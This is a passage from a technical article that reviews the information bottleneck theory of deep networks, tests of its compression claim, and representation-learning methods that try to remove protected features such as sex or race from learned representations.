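A video of Tishby's talk in Berlin spread among AI researchers in the summer of 2017. Quanta Magazine reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote to Tishby that the talk might contain "the answer to a really major puzzle". The puzzle was that large networks do well on new data, although under traditional theory models with very many parameters should overfit. Tishby's answer was that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". The theory also offered a way to compare any two networks on the same axes, and a limit that no network could exceed.

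The 2017 paper left open whether its findings would hold for larger networks and real-world problems. The abstract of a 2018 talk to the American Physical Society, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, made the stronger claim that deep networks are "provably optimal universal learning machines", at least for a certain class of problems.

Andrew Saxe questioned the claim early on, telling Quanta Magazine that some very large networks seem to generalize without a long compression phase because researchers stop their training early. Tishby replied that those networks differed from standard ones. Saxe and colleagues later disputed the two phases, their cause and their link to generalization, and the argument continues. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) found that compression often occurred but was not consistently linked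 to better generalization.

### Which information the network forgets

Even if every claim were true, a network could still keep a protected feature. The claims concern I(X;T), the total information a layer keeps about the input, and the 2017 paper never measures information about any particular feature. Suppose two trained layers each hold 5 bits about the input. The first holds mostly information about which of the 64 groups a pattern belongs to, and the second holds the likely label and 4 bits about the pattern's orientation. They would be at nearly the same point on the information plane, but only the second reveals much about orientation.

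Quanta Magazine illustrates forgetting with photographs of dogs, some of which have a house in the background. The network may learn a connection between houses and dogs from some photographs, then lose it as others counteract it, because the connection is a coincidence in a few pictures. If dogs appeared near houses more often than other animals do, the rest of the photographs would reinforce the connection, and keeping it would help the network predict. Likewise, keeping an applicant's sex would help a network trained on the loan data if sex were correlated with the target.

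## Tests of the compression claim since 2018

The 2017 experiment used one small artificial problem and one kind of neuron. Saxe and colleagues varied both, and in a paper first presented in 2018 they concluded that three claims based on the experiment do not hold in general: that compression follows fitting, that the randomness of gradient descent causes compression, and that compression explains why networks generalize.

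### Tanh networks compress, ReLU networks do not

Saxe et al. (2018) first reran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. Then they replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), a common choice in practice. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so to estimate I(X;T) they trained the network first, found its largest output, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two neurons still used an S-shaped activation function. Both the tanh and ReLU networks did well on new data.

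Two other estimators showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU. Larger networks trained on the MNIST digits showed it too, although Saxe and colleagues trained those only once because of the computation required. Softsign, a function that flattens more slowly than tanh, produced modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, produced none.

A model with a single hidden neuron explains the difference. Let X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let the neuron compute tanh(wX), and let T be the number of the bin that the output falls into, with 30 bins between −1 and 1. I(X;T) is again the entropy of T. An output lands in one of the two outermost bins when wX is above 1.68 or below −1.68. At w = 1, 9% of outputs land there, the outputs spread over all the bins, and I(X;T) is about 4.9 bits, almost the maximum. At w = 10, 87% of outputs land in the outermost bins, and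 I(X;T) is about 2 bits. As w grows further, I(X;T) approaches 1 bit, because T then depends only on whether X is positive.

With ReLU, half the inputs give an output of zero whatever w is. The outputs for the other half spread over more bins as w grows, so I(X;T) keeps rising.

Weights usually start small and grow during training. This growth is almost unavoidable in a tanh network because tanh is close to a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute only nearly linear functions. As the network learns a nonlinear function, its neurons move into the flat parts of the curve and the binned estimate falls. Gradients are small there, which may also explain why learning slows down during the compression phase.

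### Removing the randomness

The 2017 explanation for compression was that weights diffuse at random once the training error is small. To test it, Saxe and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training data and so has no randomness. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks again didn't compress.

The other evidence for diffusion was that compression began at about the point where the gradients from different examples stopped pointing in the same direction. Saxe and colleagues found the same change in ReLU and linear networks, which did not compress. It even appears in a linear network with one hidden neuron. There, the weights start too small, so nearly every example pushes them in the same direction. At the best fit, the average push is zero by definition, but individual examples still push in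 different directions. The change in the gradients is therefore a sign that training is close to its optimum.

### Generalization with and without compression

Saxe and colleagues used linear networks, in which each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, to make exact calculations. A fixed "teacher" network generates targets from Gaussian inputs and adds noise, and a "student" network learns from these examples. I(X;T) has an exact formula if Gaussian noise of a fixed size is assumed to be added to the hidden layer. The students did not compress, whether they generalized well or badly. Together with the earlier networks, they provide examples of all four combinations: compression and no compression, each with good and bad generalization.

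| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network in the 2017 setting | Tanh network with 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; one linear network | Linear network with as many training examples as inputs |

These examples show that compression, measured this way, is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. They leave open whether it helps on average.

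### Thirty relevant inputs and seventy irrelevant ones

If some inputs are pure noise, a network has to ignore them to generalize well, which seems to require compression. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear student network that had 100 inputs. They set the weights on 70 inputs to zero in the teacher network that generated the targets, so the target depended only on the other 30. They trained the student by stochastic gradient descent with five examples per batch and tracked how much information its hidden layer held about all the inputs, about the 30 relevant ones and about the 70 irrelevant ones.

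Total information about the inputs rose, with no compression phase. Information about the relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

A single linear neuron shows how the total can rise while one part falls. Let R be a relevant input and N an irrelevant one, both independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let T = aR + bN + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Then

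I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + a² + b²)

I(T;N) = ½ log₂[(1 + a² + b²)/(1 + a²)]

With a = b = 1, T holds 0.79 bits in total and 0.29 bits about N. If training raises a to 3 and leaves b, the weight on N, unchanged, the total rises to 1.73 bits but the information about N falls to 0.07 bits, because the stronger signal from R obscures the signal from N. Someone who already knew R could subtract its contribution from T, and would then learn as much about N with a = 3 as with a = 1.

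A layer can therefore carry more information about the input, moving right on the information plane, while becoming more invariant to nuisances. It does not necessarily become more invariant to a protected feature, which could be among the 30 relevant inputs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, make a related point about the objective itself. Let C be the label, or a group of labels. Then

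I(X;T) = I(T;C) + I(X;T|C)

The first term is the information T carries about the group, and the second is the information it carries about differences between inputs within a group. Zhang and colleagues construct encoders with the same total but different splits, so a penalty on I(X;T) alone is the same for all of them. They add a second penalty aimed at the within-group term, which helped classification most when training data was scarce. This second penalty still doesn't single out a protected feature. In the running example with C = Y, the encoders T = S and T = V both split their one bit into 0.119 and 0.881, so they tie under this penalty too.

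### What the bins measure

The 2017 paper and its critics both plotted estimates of I(X;T) for deterministic networks. In a deterministic tanh network, the true value is infinite or fixed at H(X) for almost any weights. Even a layer with two neurons can keep all the information about the input, because two inputs remain distinguishable even if their outputs differ only in the ninth decimal place. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that the rises and falls in the published plots "must be due to estimation errors". They show that, for the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 problem, the estimate approaches a constant 12 bits as the bins shrink.

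Saxe and colleagues made a similar check with bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, which allows about 2³² values per neuron. Most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the highest and smallest layers lost information, near the end of training, when some tanh outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that rounding merged them.

The result depends on where the bins are placed as well as on their size. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the neuron's input, which makes them narrower near outputs of −1 and 1. With these bins, the same tanh network showed no compression in most layers.

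Binning also removes two properties of mutual information that made the information plane attractive. The data processing inequality no longer applies, because the next layer receives the unbinned outputs, so a later layer can appear to hold more information than an earlier one. The estimate also depends on scale. Suppose a linear neuron multiplies a Gaussian input with variance 1 by 3, and the next neuron multiplies the result by 1. Changing these weights to 0.3 and 10 leaves the network's predictions, and therefore its generalization, unchanged. But if the analyst assumes noise with variance 1 in the hidden neuron, the estimate of I(X;T) drops from 1.66 bits to 0.06.

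### Adding real noise

Goldfeld and colleagues made the noise part of the network by adding a small independent Gaussian number to the output of every hidden neuron, both during training and in use. T is then random given X, I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights, and the data processing inequality holds again.

Small amounts of noise hardly change the network. On MNIST, an ordinary network made about 50 validation errors, and so did networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1. Errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5. With little noise, the hidden layers also stayed similar to those of the ordinary network.

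Estimating I(X;T) still takes many samples. The error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, and the guaranteed bound on it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one plot, guaranteeing an error within a tenth of the plotted range would have taken 4 billion samples. The plot was made with 4 million, after a check that more samples did not change the result.

In some of these noisy networks, I(X;T) fell during training because the outputs for different inputs clustered together. For example, suppose a single tanh neuron has four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and only the last has a different label. If the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, T identifies the input, and I(X;T) is 2 bits. Training can separate the labels by pushing the first three outputs towards −1 and the fourth towards 1. Once the noise hides the differences between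 the first three, T identifies only the input's cluster, and I(X;T) falls to h(0.25) = 0.81 bits.

Whether or not I(X;T) fell, its changes followed how tightly inputs with the same label clustered. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in deterministic networks, and showed that the binned estimate measures this clustering. So the 2017 plots recorded a real change in the network's geometry, which was mistaken for a loss of information. This matters for privacy because the small differences within a cluster are still present in a deterministic network, and anyone with access to the exact outputs may be able to use them.

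### The case for compression

After Tishby's early reply to Saxe, other researchers weakened the claim that ReLU networks don't compress. Shwartz-Ziv points to adaptive estimators, which adjust the measurement to each network's activity. Chelombiev and colleagues introduced one kind in 2019 and found some compression with ReLU. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis also notes that compression can come earlier or later in training, depending on the starting weights.

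In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) mention two more findings of compression. In 2019, Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress when the task has both relevant and irrelevant information. In 2023, Wickstrøm and colleagues saw a fitting phase and a compression phase in VGG16, a much larger network that classifies photographs. Whether compression appears therefore depends on the task, the starting weights and the estimator as well as the type of neuron.

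The defenders also have a theorem linking compression to generalization, though it took several attempts. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and his co-authors conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the error on new data and the error on n training cases is at most

√[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample in 2020. The conjecture assumes the encoder is fixed in advance, but in practice the encoder learns from the same training cases. Suppose an encoder outputs the memorised label for each of 10,000 training cases and 0 for everything else. T is a single bit, so I(X;T) is at most 1, and the formula gives a gap of less than 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the encoder makes no errors on the training cases and, if the two labels are equally common, is wrong half the time on new ones.

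Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that avoids this problem. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the gap is at most about

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training data)) / n]

The second term measures how much the encoder depends on the particular training cases. For the memorising encoder it is at least about one bit per case, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The first term is the information T holds about the input beyond its information about the label. Unlike I(X;T), it can be zero while T still predicts the label. It also enters the bound directly, whereas each extra bit of I(X;T) doubled the first term of the conjectured bound.

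In experiments with a range of architectures, estimates of these terms predicted the generalization gap well. This is the best support so far for the claim that compression helps, but that claim is much weaker than Tishby and Zaslavsky's statement that compression is necessary. The bound is only an upper limit, and Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control the error.

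### Binary networks

Another way to avoid the infinite values is to build networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer with ten such neurons has 1,024 possible patterns, so I(X;T) is at most 10 bits and can be computed without bins. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 of these networks on four data sets: the 2017 problem, MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

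Finite information can still be hard to estimate. One method is to count how often each pattern of a layer's outputs occurs among N test cases and calculate the entropy from the frequencies. If the layer is too wide, nearly every case produces its own pattern, and the estimate is close to log₂ N regardless of the true value. With 10,000 test cases, the method is reliable for layers of about ten neurons. An earlier study of binary networks used layers of 20 neurons, which can produce about a million patterns, so its estimates were unreliable even with 60,000 images.

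Within the reliable range, compression was common. In a large majority of the experiments, I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its highest value. In one MNIST network it ended just above log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, which suggests that the layer by then produced roughly one pattern per digit. But the order of events often differed from the 2017 account. In the plotted examples, I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch, and in one CIFAR-10 network it fell before I(T;Y) had risen much. The compression measure also counts any drop from the maximum, even if I(X;T) was rising again by the end.

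One study of generalization varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and compared the final I(X;T), which is lower when a layer compresses more, with accuracy on the test cases. Across 19 combinations of layer, network and data set, more compression was significantly linked to lower accuracy in 12 and to higher accuracy in four, with no clear link in the other three. The rank correlations between I(X;T) and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86.

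Their explanation is that some of the compressed layers had lost useful information. Strong weight decay can stop a network from learning the task, and its layers may then be compressed because they contain little information of any kind. They add that this doesn't explain every case, since stronger weight decay sometimes raised I(X;T). The networks were also small, and the method can't be extended to the wide layers of modern networks.

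### Language models

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish copies saved during training. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. In the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the representations first gained information about both the input and the text that follows. As the prediction loss began to level off, information about the input started a slow decline that lasted for most of the training. The version with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but then oscillated without much compression.

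The amount of training also seems to matter. In Pythia, an older model family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding its representations late in training. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that compression requires enough parameters for the amount of data, and that the larger Pythia model hadn't trained for long enough.

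Applying the information plane to models this large required several approximations. The entropy estimator scales each internal vector to length 1 and compares its direction with 100 random directions. Each vector gets a membership weight for every direction, and the weights add up to 1. Averaging these weights over many vectors gives a distribution, whose entropy is used in place of H(T). Doing the same for the vectors that share a value of X gives H(T|X). This method is fast enough for the largest models, but it ignores the length of the vectors and any differences too small for the 100 directions to distinguish. Like binning, it mainly measures how the vectors cluster.

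The input X should be all the preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average over. Most of their results therefore use only the current token as X and the next token as Y. They also tried runs of two, three and four tokens and saw two phases each time, although information about Y also fell with the longer runs. Less information about the current token doesn't necessarily mean less information about the whole text, because the vector may hold more about the context. In the larger OLMo2 models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token, and a larger share was about its context, than in the smallest model.

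Their claim that the models approach "optimal compression" also depends on a simplified bound. The true bottleneck curve was too hard to compute, so they used the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) and scored each model by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T). As they acknowledge, the true curve may lie below this line. In the running example, optimal encoders score well below the line's ratio of 1. The highest possible score is 0.32, and the minimal sufficient statistic S + V scores 0.18. The line is also not a strict limit for these models. It follows from the data processing inequality, which requires T to depend on Y only through X, but a language model computes T from the whole preceding text, not just the current token.

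Across 47 models, those with a higher ratio did better on a set of six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was stronger, at 0.76, for the amount of information a model held about which of two answers human raters preferred. These comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways, so they don't show that compression caused the better scores. They do suggest that the kind of information a model keeps matters, as well as the amount.

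### What can still be recovered

Two studies from October 2026 test what a second, simpler model can reconstruct from a network's internal activity, instead of using the information plane. Spiridonov and colleagues studied nine image networks. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to take the layer's output and reconstruct the small patch of input that produced it. In seven of the nine networks, the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovered fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last.

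Most of this loss doesn't come from training. Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones changed the average score by no more than about 0.1 in either direction. Including four networks trained on smaller images, the decoder recovered less with the trained weights than with random ones in 10 of 13 cases, usually by a small margin. The number of directions in which the input varies, relative to the number of outputs per patch, predicted the loss better. A layer with few outputs loses detail whatever it has learned. The scores are lower limits, because a more powerful decoder can recover more from the narrow layers. They also describe one layer at a time in a finished network, so they can't confirm or rule out a compression phase.

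In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple tested how much irrelevant information reaches a model's output. They gave three models an image and a question to answer in one word, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict other facts about the image from each model's hidden states (its internal vectors) and its logits (the scores it gives each possible next token before choosing one).

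The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns of results come from computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where the probe predicted the size of the object in the question and the number of other objects. The last column comes from ordinary photographs. The questions there were about something other than a person, and the probe predicted whether the photograph contained one.

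| What the probe sees | Size of the object | Average error in number of other objects | Person present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Best hidden layer | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Top 2 logits | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
| About 70 top logits | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |
| The same, with only 20 visible per answer | 66% | 1.58 | 52% |

The top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", contain little information about the rest of the image. In that sense the model compresses its input well. But the hidden states contain nearly everything the researchers looked for, and a few dozen logits contain much of it too. The probes could also predict attributes of the object that the question hadn't mentioned, though less accurately than the ones it had mentioned.

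The last row shows results for a simulated service that gives users only the 20 highest logits for each answer, as several commercial services do. Recovery is much weaker in this setting but often still better than chance. In tests on two of the tasks, probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and their accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 queries.

These results show that the information is available, not that the model uses it to answer. Keeping it may not be a failure of compression, because the bottleneck defines relevance by a single target Y, while a general-purpose model has to handle any follow-up question, including one about the person in the background. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat the attributes they tested as stand-ins for sensitive ones such as race and gender, which they did not test directly.

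## Invariance as a term in neural network training, from 2015

Starting in 2015, researchers replaced the exact information quantities, which require complete probability tables, with bounds and estimates that a neural network can compute from examples. Some researchers also added a term for the protected feature, S.

### A trainable bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, built a bottleneck from two networks. The encoder turns an input into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of T, and T is a random draw from those Gaussians. The decoder turns T into a probability for each label. Training aims to maximise

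I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)

This moves β to the compression term, as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) also notes. A large β now means strong compression, and a value of β here corresponds to 1/β in the 1999 objective.

Computing I(T;Y) requires p(y|t), which is an average over every input that could have produced t. The decoder supplies a guess, q(y|t), in its place. The average logarithmic loss of any decoder is at least H(Y|T), and the excess is the average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)). Therefore

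I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of −log₂ q(y|t)

Computing I(X;T) requires p(t), another average over all inputs. Alemi and colleagues substitute a fixed distribution r(t), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) equals I(X;T) plus D(p(t)‖r(t)), so

I(X;T) ≤ average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t))

In the running example with T = S + V, the true chances of repayment for the three codewords are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the decoder gives them as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the first bound estimates I(T;Y) as 0.239 bits instead of 0.266. If r gives each codeword a probability of one third, the second bound estimates I(X;T) as 1.585 bits instead of 1.5. Both kinds of error can only lower the estimated objective, so the true objective is at least as high as the estimate.

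H(Y) does not depend on the networks, which leaves a loss to minimise:

average of [−log₂ q(y|t) + β D(p(t|x)‖r(t))]

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is a penalty that grows with the distance between each input's Gaussian and r. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds no penalty and carries no information about the input, while one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds 3.3 bits. To train the encoder even though T is sampled at random, the method writes T as μ + σ × noise. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so gradients can pass through μ and σ.

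On MNIST, an ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of the test digits, and the bottleneck version 1.13% at β = 0.001. Above about β = 0.01 the error rose sharply, because T then held less than the log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The fixed r may reduce accuracy somewhat. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* mentions a later variant by Ian Fischer that did better, possibly because it doesn't force p(t) towards a standard Gaussian.

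The best results came when the bound on I(X;T) was between 10 and 100 bits. That is far more than the label needs, so Achille and Soatto's theorem allows T to contain a lot of information about nuisances. Like the 1999 objective, this one has no term for S. Alemi and colleagues count that as an advantage over the variational fair autoencoder, because their method finds the irrelevant parts of the input automatically, while the autoencoder's user must specify what to ignore. But finding irrelevant parts doesn't help with a protected feature that predicts Y.

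### Matching the groups

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into T and reconstructs the input from T. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, changed this design in two ways to remove S from T. They gave S to the decoder along with T, so T doesn't have to contain S for reconstruction. They also pulled T towards the same fixed Gaussian for every value of S.

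This may not be enough. Training also rewards T for predicting Y, and if Y is correlated with S, information about S can "leak" back in. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distribution of T in the two groups. For a similarity function k(t,t′) that is 1 when two representations are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the penalty is

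average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

Suppose T is 0 or 1 with equal chance in the first group and always 0.5 in the second. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so a penalty on the difference in means would be zero, even though T reveals the group completely. With k = e^(−(t − t′)²), k averages 0.684 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.779 between the groups, so the penalty is 0.126.

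With enough data and a similarity function like this one, the penalty is zero only if the distributions are the same. However, a small penalty does not guarantee little leakage. If one group uses only even multiples of 0.001 and the other only odd multiples, k barely changes between neighbouring multiples, so the penalty is close to zero even though the leakage is a full bit.

Louizos and colleagues tested the method on face photographs of 38 people (Y), each lit from one of five directions (S). A linear classifier recovered the direction of the light 96% of the time from the original images and 57% of the time from T. Guessing among five equally likely directions would be right 20% of the time, so T still contained a good deal of information about the light. Accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% with the original images to 85% with T, as one would hope when S is a nuisance.

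Another of their comparisons shows that a method can make fair predictions from a representation that isn't invariant. On the Adult data, taken from the 1994 US census, an earlier clustering method by Zemel and colleagues gave the most accurate predictions of income and the smallest difference between groups in those predictions. But a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, could recover S from that method's representation, T, so another predictor given T could still use S.

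### Training against an adversary

Another way to penalise leakage is to train a second network, the adversary, to predict S from T. The adversary minimises its own loss, while the encoder and the classifier for Y minimise

loss on Y − γ × loss on S

so the encoder gains when the adversary does badly. Most implementations use a gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015. It passes T to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradients coming back by −γ. One training step then improves the adversary and moves the encoder in the direction that hurts it.

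Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much of the protected feature this removes. Their encoder took tweets as input and was trained to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The protected feature was the author's race, gender or age, with race inferred from location and dialect. They balanced the data so that S was independent of Y and a random guess at either was right half the time. S was therefore a nuisance by the definition used here, which should make it easier to remove.

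Elazar and Goldberg found that S could still be predicted from the encoder's output better than chance, even when the adversary's accuracy had stayed around 50%, or chance level, during training. They froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict S from the encoder's output. With sentiment as the target and race as S, the adversary's accuracy was 49% and the attacker's was 56%, although the two had the same architecture and used the same data.

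| Task and protected feature | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about S in every case, but never all of it. On 166,000 tweets the encoder had not seen, the attacker for sentiment and race did even better, at 59.7%. Larger adversaries, a higher γ and several adversaries at once all helped to some extent, but none removed everything, and above γ = 5 the main task became too unstable to learn. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training for invariance.

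The adversary's failure is weak evidence because of the direction of the bound. Leakage is I(T;S) = H(S) − H(S|T), and H(S|T) is the loss of the best possible predictor of S. Any actual adversary has a loss at least that high, so

I(T;S) ≥ H(S) − the adversary's loss

An adversary that predicts S accurately from T shows that T leaks S, but T may still leak S when the predictions are poor, because the adversary's performance gives only a lower bound on the leakage. The encoder can lower this bound by removing S from T or by storing S in a form that the current adversary can't decode, and the training objective rewards both equally.

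For example, let T consist of two bits, V and a second bit that records whether S and V agree. Each bit on its own is independent of S. The best logistic regression, which can only add up the evidence from each bit, gives every applicant a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, so the bound is zero. A network with one hidden layer can combine the two bits and recover S every time, so the true leakage is 1 bit.

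### A bound from above

To guarantee low leakage, the penalty has to be at least as large as I(T;S). Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derived such a penalty. Their objective is to maximise

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T) − γ I(T;S)

where beta is again on compression and γ is the weight that they call λ. Apart from the place of beta, this is the 2002 objective of Chechik and Tishby. The new part is a way of estimating the last term without probability tables.

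The derivation uses the identity already applied to the privacy funnel, which holds because the encoder computes T from X alone:

I(T;S) = I(X;T) − I(X;T|S)

Leakage is thus everything T keeps about the input minus the part that would be new to someone who already knows S. Substituting this into the objective gives

I(T;Y) − (β + γ) I(X;T) + γ I(X;T|S)

The penalty on S has turned into stronger compression plus a reward for I(X;T|S). A network can estimate that reward by reconstructing X from T and S together. I(X;T|S) equals H(X|S) − H(X|T,S), and the loss of any decoder q(x|t,s) is at least H(X|T,S). The upper bound on leakage is therefore

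I(T;S) ≤ I(X;T) − H(X|S) + the decoder's loss

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. The method needs three networks: an encoder, a predictor for Y and a decoder that receives T and S. Moyer and colleagues get another upper bound on I(X;T) by comparing each input's Gaussian with the Gaussians of the other inputs in the batch, rather than with a fixed r.

Because the decoder receives S, the objective penalises information about S more than other information that helps reconstruction. In the running example, a bit about savings adds a penalty of β + γ, but it helps the decoder reconstruct the application, which offsets γ. A bit about sex adds the same penalty with no offset, because the decoder already has S. The objective therefore favours dropping it unless it improves the prediction of repayment by more than the penalty. If the decoder received only T, a bit about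 sex would help the reconstruction as much as a bit about savings, and the objective would no longer favour dropping one over the other.

A bad decoder makes this bound too high, which can suggest leakage where there is none, whereas a bad adversary makes the other bound too low and can hide real leakage. With T = V, a decoder that has learned the data can recover everything except the ink colour, so its loss is 1 bit and the bound is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, the true leakage. An untrained decoder that spreads its guesses evenly over the four applications with the right S has a loss of 2 bits, which raises the bound to 1 bit even though nothing leaks.

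Nobody knows H(X|S) for real data, so the bound can guide training but can't give a number of bits that a designer could promise a user. Moyer and colleagues mention another upper bound, by Song and others, which does give a number because it uses only the average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)). That average also bounds I(X;T), so it counts everything T keeps about the input as possible leakage. For T = V, it is at least 1 bit. In practice, researchers train with an upper bound and still test the result with attackers, which give lower bounds.

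The method needs S only during training, which helps when S is expensive to collect or legally awkward to use. The fair autoencoder also needs S after training, because its encoder takes S as an input.

### Results on the German and Adult data

Moyer and colleagues compared their method with the fair autoencoder and with an adversarial method by Xie and others. They trained new attackers on each method's finished representation. The Adult data has 45,222 records, Y is whether income exceeds $50,000, and S is sex. The last column is calculated from their figures. An attacker with error rate e leaves at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about a binary S, so the leakage is at least H(S) − h(e), where H(S) is 0.91 bits.

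| Method | Accuracy on income | Attacker's accuracy on sex | Leakage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the majority | 0.752 | 0.675 | 0 |
| Fair autoencoder | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.39 bits |
| Adversarial (Xie and others) | 0.831 | 0.888 | 0.40 bits |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.842 | 0.776 | 0.14 bits |

The new method predicts income as well as the fair autoencoder and leaks less to attackers with zero to three hidden layers. But 0.776 is still well above 0.675, so T is not invariant. As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary inside the Xie method did badly, while a new one easily recovered S. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and others had reported, and they say they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker.

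The German data has only 1,000 records, with credit rating as Y and age as S. Always guessing the majority age group is right 72.5% of the time. The attacker predicted age with 69.8% accuracy against the new method, 71.7% against the fair autoencoder and 81.1% against the adversarial one. Accuracy on credit was 71.0%, 72.0% and 69.5% respectively, compared with 69.5% for always guessing the majority rating. The methods learned little about credit, so this is a poor test of whether removing S leaves a useful T.

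Jaiswal and colleagues tested the same methods on Adult in their work on adversarial forgetting and got very different figures. The attacker scored 0.68 against Moyer's method and 0.67 against the fair autoencoder, about what it would score by always guessing the majority group, so both methods look almost perfectly invariant. Their representations had also lost nearly everything useful about Y, since their accuracy on income was 0.69 and 0.76, and always guessing the majority would score about 0.75. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on Y from the same trained model.

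Their own method scored 0.85 on predicting income, while the attacker scored 0.67. The method's encoder first produces a full description of the input. A second network then produces a mask, which multiplies each coordinate of the description by a number between 0 and 1. They update the adversary ten times for every update of the rest of the model, and only the mask receives its gradients. In the face experiment with five light directions, the attacker scored exactly 20%, compared with 57% against the fair autoencoder.

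These are the best results of the group, but they measure only how much a two-layer attacker network could recover. As Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge, multiplying a coordinate by 0.01 loses no information in exact arithmetic, and the method relies on rounding to erase what is left. An attacker that rescales the small coordinates might recover more.

Accuracy can also miss a leak when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose 67% of the people are men, and T sorts everyone into two halves, one 51% male and the other 83% male. The best guess in both halves is "man", so no attacker can score above 67%. T still leaks 0.09 bits about sex, and a decision rule that treated the halves differently would treat men and women differently. The attacker's logarithmic loss would reveal the leak.

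The papers also differ on which feature of Adult was protected. Louizos and colleagues and Jaiswal and colleagues say it was age. Moyer and colleagues note that the preprocessing all these papers follow specifies sex, and the plots of Adult in the fair autoencoder paper do colour the points by sex.

### What each objective penalises

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, start from a different reward. The objective above rewards I(T;Y), including the part of Y that S already predicts, and then penalises S in a separate term, so the two terms pull against each other. Their conditional fairness bottleneck rewards only I(T;Y|S), like the conditional information bottleneck described earlier. It solves

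minimise I(T;S) + I(X;T|S,Y), subject to I(T;Y|S) ≥ r

The second term is what T keeps about the input that concerns neither S nor Y, such as the ink colour. By the chain rule, everything T keeps about X falls into three parts:

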